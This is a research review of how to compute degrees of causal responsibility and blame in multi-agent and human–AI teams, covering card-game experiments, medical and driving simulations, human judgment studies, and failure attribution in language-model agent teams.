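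The main experiment covered 50 lost or drawn games for each deck size from four to eight cards, 250 in all. With six cards, the two agents take a total of 12 actions. In at least half of those games, the but-for test treated three or more of the 12 actions as part of a cause, whereas Counterfactual Eligibility would treat them as contingencies. Halpern's definition did the same with two or more actions. In most games, Halpern's definition also produced at least four combinations of cause and contingency that included superfluous actions, though most games had 13 or more causes.

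The researchers then corrected these violations and recalculated responsibility. The largest shift in any game, summed over both agents, was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. A shift of 100% would take one agent from no responsibility to full responsibility. They reported the largest shifts to show how unfair the errors could be, so typical shifts may be much smaller. The older measure was the most sensitive to ineligible actions, but removing superfluous actions changed its result in only one of the 250 games, because they make k larger and so rarely produce the largest ratio.

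The new definition satisfies both properties by design, so these counts measure how often the definitions disagree, not which one is right. They also show that the definitions disagree in cases other than stories about poison.

### What the answers depend on

The case for the new definition depends on whether people share the researchers' reactions to their examples. Halpern concedes that no convincing argument can prove a definition right, and describes the literature as "littered with attempts to define actual causality and counterexamples to them". In one of his examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the but-for test, Halpern's definition and the 2022 definition, only the first company is a cause. Halpern notes that people applying the law typically want to count the second as a contributor.

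The example of Suzy and Billy is a more serious problem for the 2022 definition. The definition starts from a but-for cause, and the bottle survives only if both throws change. If the children throw at the same moment, neither is reacting to the other, so both throws are part of the cause and each child gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The 2022 definition can't use this fact to distinguish the children because it allows only actions as contingencies. It would also assign equal responsibility to two automated systems that each issued a fatal command, even if only one command arrived in time.

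The definition also needs a description of what each agent knew and remembered. Suppose one agent makes three mistakes and another makes one, neither sees what the other does, and preventing the failure requires correcting all four mistakes. If the first agent has no memory, its degree of responsibility is 3/4. If it remembers its past actions but would still repeat the later mistakes, correcting the first mistake changes its information state from then on. The later two mistakes then become contingencies, and its degree of responsibility drops to 1/2. It seems strange that the agent is less responsible for its mistakes because it remembers them.

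An investigator needs the agents' policies to find the contingencies, because this requires knowing what each agent would have done in situations that never arose. The researchers assume that these policies and the context are known. That is reasonable for a card-playing program, but not for a human driver, whose policy nobody knows.

Even perfect knowledge of the policies and all the probabilities would not determine the causal model. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions that each lead to a crash half the time, and it crashes. In one model, a single hidden coin toss decides whether there is a crash whichever action the agent takes, so the action not taken would have failed too. In another, heads means a crash for one action and tails for the other, so the action not taken would have been safe. Both models fit the probabilities exactly, but the agent's responsibility is 0 in the first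 and 1 in the second. The card-game experiments use *Gumbel-Max* models, a popular class in which an outcome changes only if the alternative action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Both actions in this example have the same crash probability, so under a Gumbel-Max model the crash would have happened anyway.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, warn that relying on one such model can lead to invalid conclusions. They instead calculate upper and lower limits on the counterfactual probabilities, allowing for many possible causal models and for errors in the estimated probabilities. But this still requires assumptions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that limits calculated without assumptions about the causal model often run from 0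 to 1, as they would for the two actions above. Lally and colleagues narrow them by assuming, among other things, that seeing an outcome happen cannot make it less likely in the replay.

### Responsibility when nothing goes wrong

Every measure in this section is based on the actual outcome and leaves out what the agents could have known. The matcher's opening 5 counts against it because of cards that nobody had yet seen. Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame using the example of a firing squad of ten. Only one rifle has live bullets, and no marksman knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility each could expect before firing. They add that neither number captures moral responsibility, which also depends on intentions and the available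 alternatives.

In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that the harm actually happen. They observe that most existing definitions hold a group responsible only if the bad outcome occurred, the group could have prevented it, and no smaller group could have. But the law also punishes people for creating danger, for example by leaving a gun within a child's reach.

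Gladyshev and colleagues' main example is a health adviser whose patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. Treatments A, B and C reduce that chance to 55%, 30% and 10%. None guarantees survival, so on the usual definition the adviser is never responsible, even for choosing A. The researchers offer three alternative definitions, which hold an agent responsible for exceeding a set level of risk, for not choosing the safest known option, or for increasing the risk.

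Their second example shows why one rule isn't enough. A self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and none if it parks. Under the safest-option rule, the car is at fault for driving at all. Under the rule against increasing risk, it is at fault only if it speeds up, but the adviser who chose A would also be blameless, since 55% is still below 60%. The paper leaves the choice of rule to the user and presents its logic, which can express all three, as the main contribution. These rules give yes-or-no answers, so they don't determine how to divide responsibility within a group.

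Under the 2022 method, the adviser's responsibility for a patient's death depends on whether C would have saved that patient. If anyone who would die under C would also die under A, then C would have saved about 82% of the patients who die under A, and the adviser is fully responsible for those deaths. The adviser has no responsibility for the other 18%, and there is no death to explain when a patient survives. Yet the adviser made the same bad choice for every patient, and the inefficiency Δ from the 2021 paper registers it each time as a loss of 45 percentage points in the chance of survival.

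## Can responsibility be calculated for realistic human and AI teams?

Calculating degrees of responsibility takes a lot of work even for a card game. Two agents who play ten cards each take 20 actions. An investigator who changes one to four of those actions can choose them in 6,195 ways, and can replace each with several other cards. After finding changes that turn the loss into a win, the investigator must also check that no smaller set of them would have done so.

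Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, tackle this with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. This technique tries out paths through a tree of possibilities and returns most often to the branches that have done well. Each path in their tree is one set of changes to the game, and the program builds and tests it as follows:

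1. Choose a time step, an agent, and an action other than the one that agent would take at that point.
2. Either add another change at a later time step, or stop and replay the game with the changes made so far.
3. If the replay ends in a win, store the set and discard every larger set that contains it.
4. Score the set, and use the scores to decide which branches to try next.

Half the score depends on how much responsibility the set would give one of the agents, and the program switches agents each round. The other half depends on how close the team came to winning, which helps the program find promising branches before it has found any cause. If a newly stored set makes an older branch redundant, the program removes that branch and subtracts its scores from the rest of the tree.

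The program also discards sets that differ from a stored one only in the last replacement action. This does no harm here, because the 2023 paper uses the older measure of responsibility, the largest m/k. Some of the averages from the 2022 paper count such sets separately, so this search would miss some of the sets needed to calculate them.

The researchers tested the search on lost games of Euchre, Spades and team Goofspiel. For ten-card Euchre it needed at most 420,000 simulated steps to find the exact degrees of responsibility, while an exhaustive search of one game could take more than 10 billion. For ten-card Spades the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion.

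These comparisons exaggerate the gain. An exhaustive search needs the billions of steps to be certain that no cause is missing, whereas the smaller numbers count only the steps taken to reach the right answer. The researchers could recognise that point only because they had already worked out the answer exhaustively. In a new case, nobody could be sure when to stop. A brute-force search through the same tree also reached the right answer long before it finished. In ten-card Spades, the new method saved at least 30% of the steps that brute force took to reach it, not 99.99%.

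These calculations assume that the investigator knows the context, meaning the random events behind the game. When the context is unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic draw ten contexts that fit the record, calculate the degrees of responsibility in each, and average them. In over 75% of runs, neither agent's degree was off by more than 0.25. An error of 0.25 is still large on a scale from 0 to 1, since it could turn a degree of 1/2 into 1/4 or 3/4.

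More computation cannot remove this error if the record contains too little information. In the example of the driver who didn't brake on the wet road, braking works 70% of the time. If the record doesn't show whether it would have worked on this occasion, the estimate is the driver's average degree of responsibility, 0.7. The true degree is either 1 or 0, so the estimate is wrong either way.

### Tracing the effect of one action

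A degree of responsibility doesn't show how an action affected the outcome. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study this in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends a treatment in each round, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but would have lived if the AI had recommended E. That might be because E was the better treatment, or because E would have alarmed the clinician, who would have overridden it with a third treatment that worked.

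An *agent-specific effect* separates these possibilities by measuring how much of an action's effect passes through chosen agents. To find the clinician's part, the investigator first replays events with E and notes what the clinician does. The investigator then goes back to C and replays events again, keeping the AI's later actions as they really were but making the clinician act as in the first replay. If the patient now survives, the whole benefit of recommending E came from the clinician's reaction.

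An older tool, the *path-specific effect*, switches off some of the links in a causal diagram, which can give misleading results when agents keep reacting to each other. If a clinician looks only at the patient and never at the AI's recommendation, one natural version of this measure always gives zero, even though a different treatment would have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions.

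The researchers identified single changes in failed treatments that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. A trust setting determined how readily the clinician accepted the AI's recommendations. Even at a fairly high level of trust, the effect through the clinician exceeded 75 points for nearly 40% of the AI's actions. In those cases, someone who looked only at the total effect could easily mistake the clinician's contribution for the AI's.

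Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, go further and divide the whole effect of an action. In their main example the treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. Overriding it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, would have given an 82% chance of success. The calculation splits this effect in two stages:

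- First, the clinician and the AI act from then on as they would have acted after the override, but the override itself has no effect on the patient. The chance of success rises from 0 to about 0.374, which is 45.6% of the total effect.
- Then the override affects the patient as well. The chance rises by another 0.446 to 0.82, and this second part is 54.4% of the total.

The two parts always add up to the total, but their sizes depend on the order of the stages. The split would generally be different if the override affected the patient first and the later decisions changed afterwards. The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI, but they do not average over the order of agents and environment in the same way.

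In the sepsis case, 54.4% of the effect of accepting the recommendation ran through the patient, 19.1% through the clinician's own later choices, and 26.5% through the AI's later responses. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician might be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond later. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for accepting the recommendation, the sum of the first two shares. The proposal does not settle who, if anyone, should answer for the remaining 26.5%.

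The method divides the patient's part among the later steps according to how much uncertainty would disappear if the investigator knew the random events at each step. Almost all of the uncertainty disappears at step 13, so an investigator should look there. But an entirely predictable step gets no score, even if it matters a great deal.

As the clinician's trust in the AI rises, the share of the effect that runs through the clinician falls, reaching zero when the clinician accepts everything. This share is a sensible description of how effects travel, but it would be a perverse measure of blame, because a supervisor who approved every recommendation without looking would receive none.

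A second experiment uses a language model as the planner for two actors that collect and deliver objects on a grid. In the original run, both actors picked up pink objects. The researchers replayed it with the second actor forced to take a green one, and the planner responded by sending that actor to a different destination. The method attributed all of the agents' part of the effect to the second actor and none to the planner, because the planner's instruction makes no difference once a replay fixes what the actor does. An agent that can only instruct others will therefore always score zero for its responses, which is a serious limitation for holding AI managers to account.

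Both papers also assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's values have a fixed order and more luck never moves the result down that order. If the order runs from death to recovery, a patient who recovers under a weak treatment would also have recovered under one with better odds. Any set of probabilities fits some model of this kind, so observed frequencies cannot refute the assumption.

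In a simulation where six agents moved up, down or straight ahead, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors in the estimated effects, although exactly reversing the correct order did little harm. A choice among eight treatments has no obvious order, unlike recovery. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions "are often violated in practice" and suggest calculating upper and lower limits instead.

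### Simulated crashes and human judgments

*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach that doesn't require knowing how each agent would have reacted. The method goes through a recorded crash moment by moment, each time starting with the vehicles where they really were. At that moment, one group of agents acts as safely as possible while the others repeat their real actions. From then on, everyone drives as safely as possible. The remaining risk of a crash gives the group's value for that moment. The method adds up these values over time, divides them among the agents using the Shapley value, and scales the results so that the degrees of responsibility sum to 1.

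The researchers recreated three crashes from US government records in a driving simulator. A car that hit a pedestrian got a degree of responsibility of 1, and the car beside it got 0. A vehicle that pulled out of a gas station into the path of a truck also got 1. When a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle, each got 0.5, because either could have avoided the crash by stopping. The slowest calculation took 88 seconds, but they had reduced each road to at most 12 squares and assumed every manoeuvre succeeded.

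Assuming that manoeuvres never fail means that only the moment when the crash becomes unavoidable can affect the scores. Before that moment, safe driving would still prevent the crash whatever anyone had just done, and after it nothing would. A driver who speeds towards a junction therefore bears no responsibility for speeding as long as braking would still work. The calculation also leaves out traffic law, so the equal split in the U-turn case does not reflect who had the right of way.

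People judge such cases by more than counterfactuals. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived too late. The human knew about closed roads, the AI knew about traffic jams, and neither knew about accidents. At some point the AI asked the human who should drive the rest of the way. Participants rated the human's and the AI's responsibility from 0 to 100.

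The commutes came in pairs that differed only in a detail of the traffic. In one commute of each pair, the opposite decision about who should drive would have got the team to work on time, and in the other it would have made no difference. The but-for test would count the decision as a cause only in the first. On average, participants rated the human just 6.5 points more responsible in those commutes, and the 95% interval, from −0.75 to 13.78, includes zero.

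Participants also rated the human as more responsible when the decision looked wrong given what the human knew at the time. A model that combined this with the counterfactual outcome predicted the human's average responsibility ratings well, with a correlation of 0.83. For the AI, driving time alone was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96, although the AI's ratings varied little. Participants differed widely, and driving time was the best predictor for 21 of the 50.

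People's intuitions may be mistaken, so these results don't show that the formal definitions are wrong. But a court or company that used such definitions should expect many people to find the resulting judgments strange. Tsirtsis and colleagues built their experiment on the Dec-POMDP framework and cite the 2022 paper on actual causes, so the group's work has had some influence on psychology.

### Finding the culprit in teams of language-model agents

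Many AI teams now consist of language models that divide up a task and send each other written messages. When such a team fails, a developer may have to read a long record to find out why. The aim of *failure attribution* is to automate that job. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) call it "a distinct and rapidly growing research area" in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*.

The usual target for failure attribution comes from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. Experts marked the agent and step responsible for each of its 184 failed runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines this *decisive error* as the earliest step whose correction would have led the team to succeed.

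Their method, EMFA, uses a language model to trace how errors spread from step to step and to spot agents stuck in a loop. It then picks up to four suspects and judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. Two other 2026 papers use different collections of failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that includes everything each agent was shown. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a dedicated model instead of prompting a general one.

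| Method and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| **Random guess, Who&When, automatically designed teams** | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| **EMFA, same runs** | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| **Random guess, Who&When, hand-designed teams** | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| **EMFA, same runs** | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| **Language-model agent given the correct answer, TraceElephant** | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| **ASCon, a separate set of runs** | 81.0% | 63.3% |

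Finding the right step is harder in the hand-designed teams partly because their runs average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the others. EMFA got its results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the strongest models of late 2026 could probably do better.

Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete records. Who&When includes what the agents wrote but not what they were shown, and Chen and colleagues found that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. On TraceElephant, hiding the agents' inputs and the system description cut accuracy in identifying the right step from 30% to 17%. The experts who labelled TraceElephant also disagreed at first, with agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

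The benchmarks define fault differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts fails to catch it. Correcting either step would save the run, so the agent that invented the fact is at fault under the earliest-correction rule. In TraceElephant, the checker is at fault, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. This is similar to how Niu and colleagues locate responsibility at the moment a crash becomes unavoidable.

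Naming one culprit makes sense for a developer who wants to know what to repair first, but it works poorly when several agents fail together. If the three inspectors who approved the faulty machine were software agents working independently, correcting any one of them would not have stopped the delivery. The failure would then have no decisive error under the earliest-correction rule, whereas the Shapley value would assign each inspector a third of the blame.

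*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with joint failures by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one case, a web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions, a coordinator passed them on unchecked, and an assistant made up an answer from them. The method selects only the assistant's step, although all three contributed. Even this rule would produce a three-way tie for the inspectors. Wang and colleagues warn that their method is a diagnostic tool and not "an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability".

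Neither Liao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues cite Triantafyllou and Radanovic, although both groups ask the same counterfactual question. Triantafyllou and Radanovic's methods should suit language-model agents better than human drivers in one respect, because an investigator can give a language model a changed history and see what it does. This partly solves the problem of unknown policies. When Chen and colleagues reran failed tasks from suspected steps, accuracy in identifying the right step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. But to learn what would have happened on the original occasion, an investigator would also need to reproduce the original random choices. Otherwise, a rerun shows only what might happen on a similar occasion.
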